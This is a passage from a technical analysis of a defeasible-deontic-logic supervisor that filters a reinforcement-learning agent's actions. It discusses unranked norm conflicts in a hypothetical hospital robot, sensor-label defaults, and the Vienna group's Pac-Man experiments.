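With the tags missing, the 2022 version of the supervisor would look for the lesser evil. The 2024 version counts a violation only when it finds a proved obligation, so it would record no violation of either norm. The robot would then treat a contradictory norm base as if it contained no norm about the door. If a prover did return both obligations, there would be one violation for entering and one for staying out, the same counts as in an ordinary deadlock. Anyone who wants to detect the fault should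 therefore check the theorem's conditions directly rather than rely on the counts.

### How Pac-Man's norm base passes

Neufeld and colleagues prove a lemma that the theory for their vegan Pac-Man game is always consistent. The proof has little to do:

- The facts contain only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and whether a ghost is scared, so no fact contradicts another.
- The constitutive rules never have opposite conclusions.
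- The regulative rules contain only prohibitions, so they never have opposite conclusions either.
- With no opposing rules to rank, the superiority relation is empty and cannot contain a cycle.

The lemma covers every position in the game, including ones that never occurred in testing, and the authors use it to rule out inconsistency as a cause of Pac-Man's forced violations. But it shows almost nothing about how the logic handles conflict. If no rule requires eating a ghost, no theory can prove an obligation to eat one, so consistency here doesn't depend on a theorem about rankings. Any norm base containing only defeasible prohibitions would be consistent for the same reason.

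The norm base that requires Pac-Man to stand still if he eats a ghost is a slightly harder case. It ranks several rules above the ban on eating, so the superiority relation is not empty and the original proof no longer applies. Neufeld and colleagues observe that the relation is still acyclic, so the lemma's conclusion holds. No cycle can form because the ban is the lower-ranked rule in every pair. The theorem is needed here, but this norm base is far from a demanding test of it.

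### Checking every combination in advance

Neufeld's 2024 paper contains a tool that could check a norm base state by state before the robot moves. Its purpose was speed. Running SPINdle at every step of training is slow, and many states have the same relevant labels, so the supervisor keeps solving the same problem. Neufeld therefore computes a "normative filter", a table that gives the number of violations for each combination of labels and each action:

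1. Collect the labels that occur in at least one rule, and ignore the rest.
2. Generate every subset of these labels. The labels in the subset become true, and the others become false.
3. For each subset and each action, build the theory and run ViolationCount.
4. Store the result, so that the agent can look it up later.

Ignoring irrelevant labels greatly reduces the number of subsets needed. The travelling merchant's world has 38 labels, which would give about 275 billion subsets, but the rules of his "pacifist" norm base mention only two of them, "in danger" and "attacked", so four subsets are enough. Neufeld's program built the filter in 484 milliseconds. Training for 500 episodes then took 3 milliseconds instead of 733, so the filter saved more time in that one run than it took to build.

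As published, the algorithm does not test for consistency. It would need an extra step that flags any run in which SPINdle returns both an obligation and its opposite, or gives a literal no tag. Missing tags can also come from circular definitions, so someone would have to inspect those cases. With this step, the search would cover every combination of the relevant labels, including unforeseen ones, and could also list the deadlocks.

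The computation time doubles with each label. The table is based on five actions and the average of 1.1 milliseconds per run that Neufeld and colleagues reported for Pac-Man, where theories rarely exceeded fifty rules.

| Relevant labels | Runs of the prover | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,120 | 6 seconds |
| 20 | 5.2 million | 1.6 hours |
| 30 | 5.4 billion | 68 days |
| 40 | 5.5 trillion | 192 years |

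The runs are independent, so a hundred machines could handle thirty labels in about sixteen hours, but forty labels would still take too long. The hospital would also have to repeat the search after every change to its rules or rankings, which is practical if the search takes 1.6 hours but not if it takes 68 days.

Neufeld suggests shrinking the search further by dropping combinations that no state has, such as a merchant being at a tree and at the market at once. This is sensible when the table is only used to speed up training, but risky for a safety check, because people may wrongly rule out a possible combination, and a faulty sensor can report an impossible one.

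The hospital does not need to enumerate states if it only wants to rule out contradictory obligations. A program can search the rankings for cycles in time proportional to the number of rules and ranking entries, then compare each pair of strict rules with opposite conclusions. If their premises are all labels, the two rules can clash unless one requires a label that the other requires to be absent. When one strict rule's conclusion is a premise of another, finding a clash becomes a satisfiability problem, which can be hard in the worst case but which standard solvers often handle well. The simplest policy is to allow no opposing strict rules and to keep stipulated obligations out of the facts.

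## States in which the rules are consistent but silent or mistaken

A norm base can pass every consistency check and still give the robot no instruction, or the wrong one. This happens at the ward door when an alarm sounds during a quarantine, or when a sensor misses the person standing next to the robot. The theory contains no contradiction in either case, so a search for cycles or clashing strict rules finds nothing.

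### An alarm in a quarantined ward

When "alarm" and "quarantine" both hold, r2 requires the robot to enter, but r1 and r3 forbid it. The only ranking is r2 > r1.

1. The proof of +∂_O enter fails. Rule r2 is applicable and defeats r1, but nothing defeats r3.
2. The proof of +∂_O ¬enter fails too. Rules r1 and r3 are applicable, but neither outranks r2.
3. The theory therefore yields −∂_O enter and −∂_O ¬enter, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

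Entering, waiting and taking the detour therefore all pass the filter in both the original supervisor and the 2024 version. These actions have Q-values of 8.18, 5 and 3 respectively, so the robot enters the quarantined ward.

The robot enters because entering saves time, and it would also enter if it were carrying clean towels. If the detour had the highest Q-value, the robot would drive past the alarm. The people who wrote r2 and the people who wrote r3 disagree about what the robot should do here, but neither group wanted the choice to depend on delivery time.

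Without an alarm, the quarantine requires the robot to stay out, whatever its Q-values are. Any alarm, including one from a faulty refrigerator, has the side effect of removing this prohibition, and it imposes no obligation instead.

### How the conflict appears in the output

The theorem prover does not mark such a state as a conflict. Spindle-Rust is a recent port of SPINdle to the programming language Rust (*Getting Started*). Spindle-Rust's *Troubleshooting* covers this case. The symptom is that neither a statement nor its negation has a positive defeasible tag, the cause is "conflicting rules without superiority", and the fix is to add a ranking. A user has to notice that an expected conclusion is missing and then search the rules for the reason. The Vienna supervisor runs the original SPINdle, so the port's manual is only indirect evidence of what the supervisor receives, but it is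 consistent with the proof conditions.

The missing conclusion is hard to notice because the same pair of minus tags can have several causes. The table covers all eight combinations of labels under the hospital's original four rules.

| Labels that hold | Entering is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| none | forbidden | nothing opposes r1 |
| quarantine | forbidden | nothing opposes r1 and r3 |
| alarm | obligatory | r2 defeats r1 |
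| alarm, escort | obligatory | r2 defeats r1 |
| escort | neither | d1 blocks r1 |
| quarantine, escort | neither | d1 blocks r1 and r3 |
| alarm, quarantine | neither | r2 and r3 block each other |
| alarm, quarantine, escort | neither | r2 and r3 block each other, and d1 also blocks r3 |

Four of the eight states end in "neither", but the hospital intended that result in only one of them, where an escorted robot is at an ordinary closed ward. The prover returns the same two tags for entering in all four states. It also returns those tags for waiting, which none of the hospital's rules mention.

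The supervisor's own records don't help much either. Neufeld and colleagues configured it to store a description of the state when the list of compliant actions is empty, and here the list is full. It can also log every conclusion, but somebody would have to know which minus tags to look for. When an agent's action looks wrong, Neufeld's procedure is to run the supervisor again on that state and action. If it finds no violation, Neufeld concludes that either the method of detecting the violation is at fault or the norm base or its implementation is too permissive. A nurse who found the robot in a quarantined room would get this result and would then have to find the missing entry herself.

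After each run, a program could search SPINdle's inference log for actions with both minus tags and at least one applicable strict or defeasible rule on each side. This would flag the two states in which r2 and r3 block each other, but not the case of an escorted robot at an ordinary closed ward, where the only applicable rule in favour of entering is a defeater.

There is some doubt about how the early supervisor handles the conflict. Neufeld and colleagues have it return an empty list if SPINdle does not supply a full set of conclusions. Two minus tags are a full set under the proof conditions, which would rule out an empty list here. But their 2022 paper links the empty list to conflicts that no defeasible mechanism has resolved, which could also describe r2 and r3. If an implementation treated the conflict this way, LesserEvil would run. LesserEvil classifies a rule as defeated only if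 a fact, a defeater or a stronger rule overrides it, so entering would score 1, and waiting and the detour would score 3 each. The robot would then stay out, whereas it would enter under the first reading, so the hospital should test this state before relying on either.

### When a disputed fact is the premise of another rule

The conflict between r2 and r3 ends at the door, because no other rule depends on its outcome. Disputes about facts often go further. Suppose somebody shows the robot a staff badge with an expiry date in the past and asks it to open a medicine cabinet. The norm base contains four rules:

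- badge ⇒_C staff
- expired ⇒_C ¬staff
- ⇒_O ¬open
- staff ⇝_O open

The robot must not open the cabinet, but a defeater lifts this ban for staff. Under one rule, the person's badge suggests that they are staff. Under another, the expiry date suggests that they are not. Both rules apply and neither outranks the other, so "staff" is *ambiguous*. Logicians disagree about whether an ambiguous statement should still count against other conclusions.

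Under **ambiguity blocking**, it does not.

1. The theory cannot prove "staff", so −∂_C staff holds.
2. The defeater needs "staff" as a premise, so the prover discards it.
3. No counter-argument to the ban remains, and +∂_O ¬open follows.

The supervisor deletes "open", and the cabinet stays shut.

Under **ambiguity propagation**, the dispute carries over to whatever depends on it. A counter-argument can be dismissed only if one of its premises lacks support, which is a stricter test than the premise being unproved. Roughly, a statement has support if a chain of rules leads to it and no stronger applicable rule defeats any link in the chain. The badge rule gives "staff" support, since the expiry rule does not outrank it. The defeater therefore still counts against the ban, and the theory cannot prove +∂_O ¬open. Opening the cabinet is therefore weakly permitted, and the robot opens it if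 its Q-values favour that.

Propagation is more cautious than blocking because it draws fewer conclusions from disputed evidence. But some of the conclusions it omits are prohibitions, so a filter that deletes only forbidden actions lets more actions through. In the standard versions of the two logics, everything that follows under propagation also follows under blocking, so switching the original supervisor to propagation could loosen its filter but never tighten it. The effect on the 2024 violation count is harder to predict, because that count treats an obligation as violated when the theory cannot prove that the agent fulfils it, and propagation makes facts as well as prohibitions harder to prove.

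The Vienna supervisor uses blocking, since its proof conditions discard a rule as soon as one premise has a minus tag. SPINdle is not limited to blocking, because Lam and Governatori (2010) showed in *On the problem of computing ambiguity propagation and well-founded semantics* how to extend it to both variants. Blocking seems better for a filter, but the case for propagation is stronger when judging somebody's past conduct. If a nurse whose badge expired yesterday opened the cabinet herself, logging this as forbidden without qualification would treat her status as settled against her when it is still an open question.

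Blocking kept the cabinet shut only because the hospital wrote a general ban with an exception for staff. If the hospital had written ¬staff ⇒_O ¬open instead, the ban would depend on the disputed fact. The theory cannot prove ¬staff either, so the robot could open the cabinet under both variants. Rule authors who want disputed cases to end in a prohibition should put the uncertain fact in the exception rather than in the ban.

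### A relevant feature without a label

Suppose there is an oxygen leak behind the ward door, and the hospital has no label for oxygen leaks. The supervisor builds the same theory as it would for a ward without a leak and reaches the same result. Neufeld's normative filter relies on a complete search through all combinations of labels, but even that search cannot find a hazard that has no label.

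This problem arose in a version of Pac-Man where the blue ghost is the only ghost Pac-Man is forbidden to eat. Ghosts become scared, and can then be eaten, when he eats a power pellet. In one game, Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved into a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule forbade it. The game then made the ghost scared before deciding which of the two would eat the other, and Pac-Man ate the ghost. Neufeld and colleagues note that the move did not strictly violate any norm in the norm base. The supervisor's theory contained no facts about the pellets. The researchers could find the case because the game counts eaten ghosts independently of the supervisor. A hospital would need a similarly independent record of harm to find such cases.

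The supervisor sometimes lacks information that the policy has, because the policy's Q-values depend on the full state, not just the labels. A robot that often got stuck on wet floors during training may have learned to avoid them, even if no label represents water. When the supervisor only forbids actions, the robot can still use this experience to choose among the rest. When an alarm makes it obligatory to enter an area with a wet floor, the supervisor returns only that action, and the robot's experience has no effect. Obligations to take one particular action are therefore riskier than prohibitions in a state with unlabelled features.

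### Labels that are false by default

The translator turns every missing label into a negated fact. If the camera fails to recognise a nurse's new uniform, the translator adds "¬escort" to the theory even though she is standing beside the robot. Defeater d1 then does not apply, so the robot refuses to enter the closed ward. If the hospital never installed an escort detector, the exception is in the norm base but can never take effect.

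The same default can also disable a prohibition. A broken quarantine sensor produces "¬quarantine", so r3 never applies. When an alarm sounds, r2 defeats r1 and the robot must enter a ward that may be infectious. A missing label disables any rule that has it as a premise, which makes the supervisor stricter if the rule is an exception and more permissive if it is a prohibition.

One could instead leave a statement out of the facts when the sensor has no reading. Neufeld's formal definition of the supervisor adds the negated facts, but a later passage in the same paper treats a state's labels as the only facts about it. The difference does not affect r2, r3 or d1, because their premises are positive and fail either way. It does affect a rule such as ¬escort ⇒_O ¬enter, which applies only if the theory contains or derives "¬escort".

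Leaving unknown statements out has the advantage that the hospital can then choose its own default for each one. It could write:

- ⇒_C quarantine

If the sensor gives no reading, nothing opposes this rule, so the ward counts as quarantined and r3 applies. If the sensor reports no quarantine, "¬quarantine" is a fact, which the defeasible rule cannot override. This pessimistic default has no effect if the translator adds "¬quarantine" whenever the label is missing, because the negated fact always overrides it.

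The norm base cannot directly express "if the robot does not know whether there is a quarantine, stay out" because, as Neufeld points out, a failure to prove something cannot trigger a rule in this logic. The hospital would need either a default like the one above or an extra label such as "sensor-fault", which some other part of the robot would have to set correctly.

### Wrong labels and wrong overrides

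A sensor can also report something that isn't there. If the robot mistakes a ringing telephone for an alarm at an ordinary closed ward, r2 applies and defeats r1. The mistake turns a prohibition into an obligation, so the supervisor returns "enter" as the only action.

In the table of eight states, an error in the alarm label changes the result for three of the four combinations of the other two labels, while errors in the quarantine and escort labels each change it for two. Only an alarm error can make entering obligatory where it should be forbidden. Wrongly labelling an escort as present turns "forbidden" into "neither", which lets the robot enter when it shouldn't but does not require it to.

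Even a fairly accurate detector can cause trouble. If it reports a false alarm at one door in two hundred, a robot that passes two hundred closed wards a day will, on average, have to enter one by mistake every day.

The hospital could reduce the damage by requiring a second sign of an emergency:

- alarm, confirmed ⇒_O enter

A single false reading would then have no effect, but the robot would also stay outside during a real emergency if the confirmation failed to arrive. If the alarm rule were written as a defeater, alarm ⇝_O enter, a false alarm would only permit the robot to enter, not oblige it to. The same would be true of a real alarm, so the robot might take the detour instead. The better choice depends on how often each sensor is wrong and how bad each mistake would be, and the norm base contains neither figure.

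### Possible defaults for unranked conflicts

Once a supervisor can detect an unranked conflict, its designers can choose a default response, and the simplest is to enforce the prohibition. The robot would then stay out of the quarantined ward, and a patient might wait for emergency supplies. Neufeld and colleagues already treat uncertain outcomes in a similar way, by requiring Pac-Man to avoid any move that might lead to eating a ghost. Yet their supervisor allows an action that one applicable norm forbids and another requires.

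This default is safe only if the supervisor applies it after the proof, by deleting "enter" when the check has found an unresolved conflict about it. Adding the missing entries to the ranking instead, with the prohibition above the obligation in each unranked pair, can break the consistency guarantee. In the version of the norm base with r4, this would add r3 > r2 and r1 > r4, which completes the cycle of four rules that can make entering both obligatory and forbidden.

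Engesser and Ciabattoni's weighted logic can count both norms as in force, which is more even-handed. At the ward door, entering would break the quarantine rule, and waiting or taking the detour would break the alarm rule, so each action has one violation. If all violations count equally, the supervisor returns all three actions, and the robot enters the ward as before. The state now counts as a deadlock, so the supervisor would at least record it for later inspection. The robot would behave differently only if the hospital gave the norms different weights.

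Stopping when norms conflict can favour one norm over another. A robot that stops at the ward door obeys the quarantine and ignores the alarm. In a narrow corridor, it could block a resuscitation team. A robot that stops may also stay stopped indefinitely. Neufeld and colleagues describe how Pac-Man can get stuck when the supervisor removes his best move and the policy's second choice is to stand still. He then stays there until something in the game changes, and a ghost may eat him before that happens.

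The robot can ask a person, who may know things the norm base lacks, such as whether the alarm is for a cardiac arrest. But a nurse may need minutes to answer, and the robot has to do something in the meantime. The request would also need to identify the two conflicting rules, and staff may stop reading requests if there are too many. Asimov's story about the robot circling a selenium deposit shows what can happen when a robot has no way to ask. In Neufeld's summary, the robot leaves its loop only after one of the humans puts himself in mortal danger, which triggers the higher-ranking First Law.

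A general ranking avoids the delay by applying a principle to every conflict that has no specific entry. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) discusses the legal principles of specificity, date and authority, which researchers on multi-agent systems commonly use for this purpose. The calculus models what other people want, based on what they have said and when. An obligation inferred from an earlier statement holds unless a later statement contradicts it. For example, somebody says that you must help cook on Monday, and later says that you must not help cook in the morning. The two contexts overlap on Monday morning, and the calculus proves that helping is impermissible at that time because the prohibition came later.

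An alarm during a quarantine is the same kind of overlap between two contexts. In the hospital, the principle would always produce an answer if no two rules had the same date. If the quarantine rule is newer, the robot stays out. But if the hospital then reissues its alarm procedure to correct a telephone number, the alarm rule becomes newer and the robot goes in. Dates are easy to compare, and ordering rules by date never creates a cycle, but the dates have little to do with whether the patient or the quarantine matters more.

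A general fallback can also be applied where no conflict exists. Olson and colleagues argue that "you must cook on Monday" and "helping cook in the morning is optional" do not conflict, because any kind of cooking fulfils the duty, so it does not require helping. Earlier work treated the pair as a conflict and resolved it in favour of the more specific norm. The travelling merchant's choice between singing and unloading his goods was a false conflict for the same reason. A supervisor that applied a ranking there would forbid one of two acceptable ways to comply.

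### The case for leaving the choice to the policy

One can reasonably argue against all these defaults. To minimize interference, Neufeld's supervisor intervenes only when the trained agent is about to do something non-compliant, and its only authority to restrict the robot comes from the norm base. If the hospital has not decided whether an alarm overrides a quarantine, a program that picks one is making hospital policy. It may also be better to leave the gap visible, since people can mistake an invented answer for a decision that somebody made.

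The argument is strongest when little is at stake. Suppose the cleaning department wants robots to keep left in a corridor and the catering department wants them to keep right. The robot can take the faster side without causing harm. Asking a human for guidance at every corridor would be a nuisance, and prohibiting both sides would be worse.

The argument is less convincing for the quarantined ward, because it treats a conflict between norms like an absence of norms. When no rule mentions an action, the rule-writers have given no reason to restrict it, and the designers trained the policy to choose by reward. When r2 and r3 conflict, two departments have each given a reason that was meant to override the robot's ordinary goals. The norm base doesn't settle which reason is stronger, but it doesn't follow that saving time should decide between them.

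A supervisor could account for this difference by leaving the policy free where no rule applies and using a default only where the log contains applicable obligation rules on both sides. The hospital could choose the default separately for each action, for instance keeping the robot out of disputed wards but having it take the faster side of disputed corridors. The check would still miss the escorted robot at a quarantined ward. The only rule in favour of entering is a defeater, so the log looks the same as when an exception works as intended.

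## What the Pac-Man experiments tested

Overrides matter most in cases like the alarm in a quarantined ward, but norms seldom conflict in the maze used for the supervisor's first experiments, which Neufeld and colleagues published in 2021 and 2022. These experiments show how well the filter enforces a single ban, and a few also show how defeaters affect an agent that collects reward.

### The game and the agents

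Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. He gets 10 points for each pellet and loses 1 for each time step. Clearing the maze earns him 500 points, and colliding with a ghost loses him 500 and ends the game. Eating either of the two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared" for a while. Scared ghosts move at half speed, and Pac-Man gets 200 points for eating one. Neufeld and colleagues put the highest possible score at 2170, or 1370 without eating ghosts. The 800-point difference comes from eating both ghosts after each power pellet.

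The ban on eating ghosts comes from *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), where the agent had to infer the ban from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The Vienna group instead wrote it as a rule, ⇒_O ¬eat, and called the agent that obeys it "vegan" Pac-Man.

The game has too many states for a practical table of Q-values, so the agent estimates each Q-value as a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from some object, and adjusts the weights during training. The researchers trained a "safe" policy with an algorithm that did not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so the agent learned to avoid all ghosts. They trained a "hungry" policy with an algorithm that did distinguish them, and this agent learned to eat scared ghosts for the points. In 2021 each test consisted of 100 games.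 For the 2022 paper, the group trained the agents on 250 games, tested them on 1,000, and added an agent that moves at random.

### Playing with and without the ban

The table gives the 2022 results. Each row covers 1,000 games.

| Policy | Norm base | Games won | Mean score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | none | 0% | −445.44 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
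| random | vegan | 0% | −449.13 | 0 | 0.003 |
| safe | none | 90.5% | 1208.11 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| safe | vegan | 91.4% | 1216.67 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| hungry | none | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| hungry | vegan | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 0.023 | 0.02 |

The hungry policy ate about 1,740 ghosts in 1,000 games without the supervisor and 43 with it, and the policy won about as often in both cases. Its mean score fell by 398 points with the supervisor. The missing ghosts account for about 339 of those points, and the rest presumably reflects detours and other changes in play. The small changes in games won could be due to chance, because two batches of 1,000 games by the same agent could easily differ by a percentage point.

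This is strong evidence that the filter works, but weaker evidence that Pac-Man needs a logic to obey this particular norm. Without a supervisor, the safe policy ate 67 ghosts in 1,000 games, and its score of 1208.11 was almost the same as the supervised hungry policy's. Training Pac-Man to avoid all ghosts would therefore mostly suffice if the only goal were to stop him eating them. The supervisor's advantages over such training are a replaceable norm base and a readable log, which these results do not measure.

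The earlier tests also show that results from 100 games can be misleading. In 2021 the supervised hungry policy ate no ghosts, and Neufeld and colleagues reported full compliance. At the 2022 rate, it would be expected to eat about four. The amount of training also differed, so chance may not fully explain the difference.

The same caution applies to the comparison with Noothigattu and colleagues. Their agent has one policy that maximises points and another that follows the demonstrated constraint, and an orchestrator chooses between them at each step. Neufeld and colleagues cite the 2019 version of that work, in which the agent averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1268.5 points over 100 games. The supervised agents averaged 0.02 ghosts with the safe policy and 0.043 with the hungry one. An average of 0.03 over 100 games is only three ghosts, which is too few to show which method complies better.

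The methods differ more clearly in how they treat the ban. In the orchestrator, a numerical setting controls the trade-off between sparing ghosts and scoring points. The supervisor does not trade compliance for points, even if Pac-Man loses the game as a result.

Sparing ghosts may have little to do with ethics. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) drily calls Pac-Man's behaviour "presumably" ethical insofar as he eats no ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues conceded in 2021 that the game offers few opportunities to work with meaningful norms.

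### How long the prover took

The reasoning was fast enough for this maze. SPINdle's average run took about a millisecond, and its slowest run in the vegan tests took 97 milliseconds. Comparing the options when no action complied took at most 114 milliseconds.

The supervisor runs the prover before every move, which adds overhead even with a small norm base of about fifty rules. Neufeld and colleagues call this overhead substantive and expect it to limit applications that must process large amounts of data very quickly. A faster reasoner helps somewhat. In 2023, Hatschka and colleagues used a different reasoner in the same Pac-Man framework, and the average running time for the vegan norm base was 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.1 seconds with SPINdle.

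### When Pac-Man has no way out

Most of the ghosts that vegan Pac-Man ate were probably unavoidable by the time the supervisor could act. The supervisor logged states in which no action complied with the norms. In nearly all of them, Pac-Man was in a passage with a scared ghost on either side. The only exception, which occurred once in two thousand games, was a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

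Neufeld and colleagues offer a proof that these are the only two configurations that force a violation. The norm base is consistent and contains nothing but prohibitions, so the list of compliant actions can be empty only if every available action is forbidden. Pac-Man can always stop, and the proof goes through the number of directions in which he can also move:

1. He cannot have zero exits, because he would have to be walled in on all sides.
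2. With one exit, he is in a dead end, and one ghost is enough to trap him.
3. With two exits, he is in a corner or a tunnel, and it takes a ghost on each side.
4. With three or four exits, at least one stays open, because there are only two ghosts.

The proof's fourth step assumes that each ghost blocks at most one exit, which is true where corridors are one cell wide but not in open space. The group's cautious rules forbid a move if a scared ghost is within one step of the cell where Pac-Man would end up. Suppose he can go north, east or south. A ghost in the cell to the north rules out both going north and stopping. A second ghost diagonally to the south-east is one step from both remaining cells, so it rules out the other two moves, leaving him no permitted action. The proof therefore needs an extra premise about the shape of the maze, and it would not carry over to an open space such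 as a hospital lobby.

"Forced" also has a limited meaning here. Pac-Man could often have avoided the trap by not entering the passage a few moves earlier.

### Defeaters that a violation switches on

Two norm bases from 2022 added defeaters to the vegan ban. In "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man may eat any ghost for the rest of the game once he has eaten one. In "switch", eating a blue ghost lifts the ban only for blue ghosts, and eating an orange ghost lifts it only for orange ones. With a separate ban for each colour, the exceptions for the blue ghost are:

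- **all-or-nothing:** violated ⇝_O eat-blue
- **switch:** violated-blue ⇝_O eat-blue

The current state does not record that a ghost was eaten fifty moves ago, so the researchers added persistent facts, which stay in the theory until the game ends.

| Norm base | Games won | Mean score | Violations in 1,000 games | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-or-nothing | 91.4% | 1231.7 | 55 | 97 |
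| switch | 90.6% | 1215.83 | 57 | 68 |

The defeaters worked as intended. Under all-or-nothing, Pac-Man ate 42 ghosts that the original ban would have protected. Under switch, he ate 11 more ghosts after the first violation, one in each of 11 games, and no game in the logs contained a second violation. Neither norm base needed a superiority relation. In about 94 out of 100 games, Pac-Man never broke the ban, so the defeater never applied.

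The number of first violations was more surprising. Plain vegan Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, so he could hardly have committed more than 43 violations, but the two norm bases with exceptions produced 55 and 57 first violations. The exceptions cannot have caused the increase directly, since they have no effect until a violation has occurred.

Neufeld and colleagues attribute the rise to learning. Under the plain ban, Pac-Man seldom ate a ghost, so the occasional 200 points barely affected the learned values. With an exception in force, he could keep eating ghosts for points. In their account, these rewards affected the learner more strongly and led Pac-Man into more situations where he could not avoid eating a ghost. The filter would not have prevented this, because entering such a situation breaks no rule.

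The account is plausible because, under all-or-nothing, a forced violation can earn up to 800 points: 200 for the first ghost and 600 for three more. An agent that learns from points has no reason to avoid being forced to eat the first ghost. Any exception that starts with a violation could create the same incentive, in Pac-Man or elsewhere, even if no one intended it.

The evidence for this explanation is weak, though. It requires the agent to keep learning while it plays under the supervisor, but the paper presents the supervisor as an addition to an agent that has already learned its policy. The paper reports no comparison with learning switched off, which would have separated the two possibilities. Chance could also have played a part, since counts of around fifty often differ by ten or more between batches. On the other hand, the number of games with a violation may have risen more than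 these totals suggest, because an all-or-nothing game can contain only one violation, while a plain vegan game can contain several. The best plain vegan game scored 1708, which is impossible without eating at least two ghosts.

As a remedy, the group proposed bringing the norms into training, for example by denying the agent any reward that results from a violation. Neufeld (2022) then used the supervisor during training. In the dissertation that followed, Neufeld judged filtering and norm-guided training "effective, albeit flawed" and recommended using them together.

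### A duty to stand still

Among the 2022 Pac-Man norm bases, only "passive vegan" has entries in its superiority relation. It keeps the ban on eating ghosts but requires Pac-Man to stand still if he eats one. The researchers took one state from the log of an earlier vegan test and compared the supervisor's advice before and after adding this rule. They did not run a batch of games with the "passive vegan" norm base.

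In that state, Pac-Man is in a passage with one scared ghost directly to his east and another around the corner to the north-west. He can go east, go west or stop, and each of these might lead to eating a ghost. The norm base contains these rules, with a version of the second for every action:

- **vegan:** ⇒_O ¬eat
- **r-west:** scared, west-range, O(west) ⇒_O eat
- **ctd:** eat ⇒_O stop

The superiority relation has five entries, one per action, which rank r-west and its counterparts above vegan. As printed, the premise of ctd is the plain fact "eat", which none of these rules establishes. The example works if one reads the premise as O(eat), which follows the paper's convention of keeping actions under a deontic operator.

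For west, the lesser-evil comparison goes as follows:

1. The supervisor adds O(west) to the facts, so r-west applies.
2. Since r-west > vegan, the theory proves O(eat), and the log lists vegan as defeated.
3. O(eat) triggers ctd, which demands that Pac-Man stop.
4. He cannot stop and go west at once, so the supposed obligation to go west defeats ctd as well.

Supposing O(east) gives the same result. If the supervisor supposes O(stop), vegan again loses, because the ghost to the east could walk into Pac-Man. But ctd is now consistent with the supposed action and counts as applied, so stopping gets the best score and the supervisor returns only that action.

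Without the superiority entries, r-west and vegan would block each other at step 2. The theory would not prove O(eat), ctd would never apply, and the supervisor would have no reason to prefer stopping.

These entries are only for this comparison. Nothing in the game obliges Pac-Man to move in any direction, so in ordinary play no obligation conflicts with the ban. But at the ward door, an actual alarm triggers a rule that overrides a ban.

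The other 2022 variants, which restricted the ban to blue ghosts or put parts of the maze off limits, contained only prohibitions. So none of the Pac-Man tests of 2021 and 2022 involved two standing norms with opposite demands, ranked or unranked. Neufeld and colleagues leave norm bases with "more elaborate conflict resolution mechanisms" to future work.

### Pac-Man after 2022

Hatschka and colleagues used the same maze to test a norm base with priorities, which they called "weak vegan". Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost. He must not eat the orange ghost unless he has already eaten one, and he must stop for one move after eating a ghost. The first norm outranks the other two. In 1,000 games, he ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. Under the plain vegan ban, with the same supervisor, he had eaten 13 blue and 18 orange.

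The shift towards orange is expected if the priority decides which ghost Pac-Man eats when trapped between them, although the exception for orange ghosts also contributes. The superiority relation could not have produced this choice by ranking the two bans, because "do not eat the blue ghost" and "do not eat the orange ghost" are not opposites. Hatschka and colleagues instead rank norms by how bad it is to break them.

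*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) introduced a direct conflict between norms. In a smaller maze, the agent must not eat ghosts but must also eat one before its score reaches 100, and the second norm has priority. The agent learns from penalties for violations, without a supervisor or theorem prover. The researchers search for penalties that give the right balance.

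The experiments used two standard methods to train neural networks, and each result was averaged over 20 policies, with 10,000 games per policy. With the better method, the agent missed its deadline for eating a ghost in 3.6% of games and broke the ban 1.03 times per game, close to the one violation that the conflict makes unavoidable. With the other method, it missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. A third norm, that the agent must give up a turn after eating a ghost, caused little trouble, and with the better method the agent broke it about three times in 1,000 games. When the agents had to learn from images of the screen, training on the conflicting norms failed to produce good policies.

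Neufeld and colleagues also compare their agents with the supervised agents of 2022 on the plain vegan ban. Their agents averaged 0.005 and 0.009 violations per game, compared with 0.02 and 0.04 for the supervised agents, even though the supervised agents played in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid. An agent can learn to stay out of traps through training, but it cannot learn this from a filter that checks one move at a time.

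The conflict over eating a ghost shows the same limit. Defeasible deontic logic could express the priority with one entry that ranks the duty to eat a ghost above the ban. But no ghost is scared at the start of the game, so no available move fulfils the duty. Under the 2024 definition, every action would then count as one violation, so the supervisor would return them all. Whether Pac-Man reached a power pellet in time would depend only on the policy.

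## Changing the rules after an unforeseen case

The owners of a norm base often discover a gap only when the agent does something they did not want. They can then add a rule, widen a ban or change the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues tried the first two on Pac-Man, and one of their repairs did far more damage than the fault it was meant to fix.

### How the blue ghost came to light

"Vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. In a first test of 100 games, after only 100 games of training, he ate one blue ghost. Neufeld and colleagues checked the test records and found the power-pellet case described earlier, in which the ghost becomes edible just after the supervisor approves the move, so Pac-Man breaks no rule.

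The supervisor's violation reports are the obvious place to look for such cases. Whenever the supervisor finds no compliant action, it saves a timestamped file with the available actions and every character's position, so that people can reconstruct the scene. In 2021 Neufeld and colleagues called the power-pellet case a violation, and credited these reports with revealing four points in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. This is puzzling given their 2022 description of the reports, because Pac-Man did have compliant actions in the power-pellet case. The supervisor counted the fatal move among them, so by that description it would not have saved a report.

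Violation reports alone are therefore not enough for anyone who copies the design. They cover states where the supervisor finds no way to comply, but not states where it wrongly approves a move. The full log of conclusions covers both, but a reviewer needs a reason to open the log for a particular game, such as the game's own count of eaten ghosts.

### The avoid rule

The researchers responded with a new prohibition, which they called "avoid":

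- **avoid:** ⇒_O ¬enter-danger

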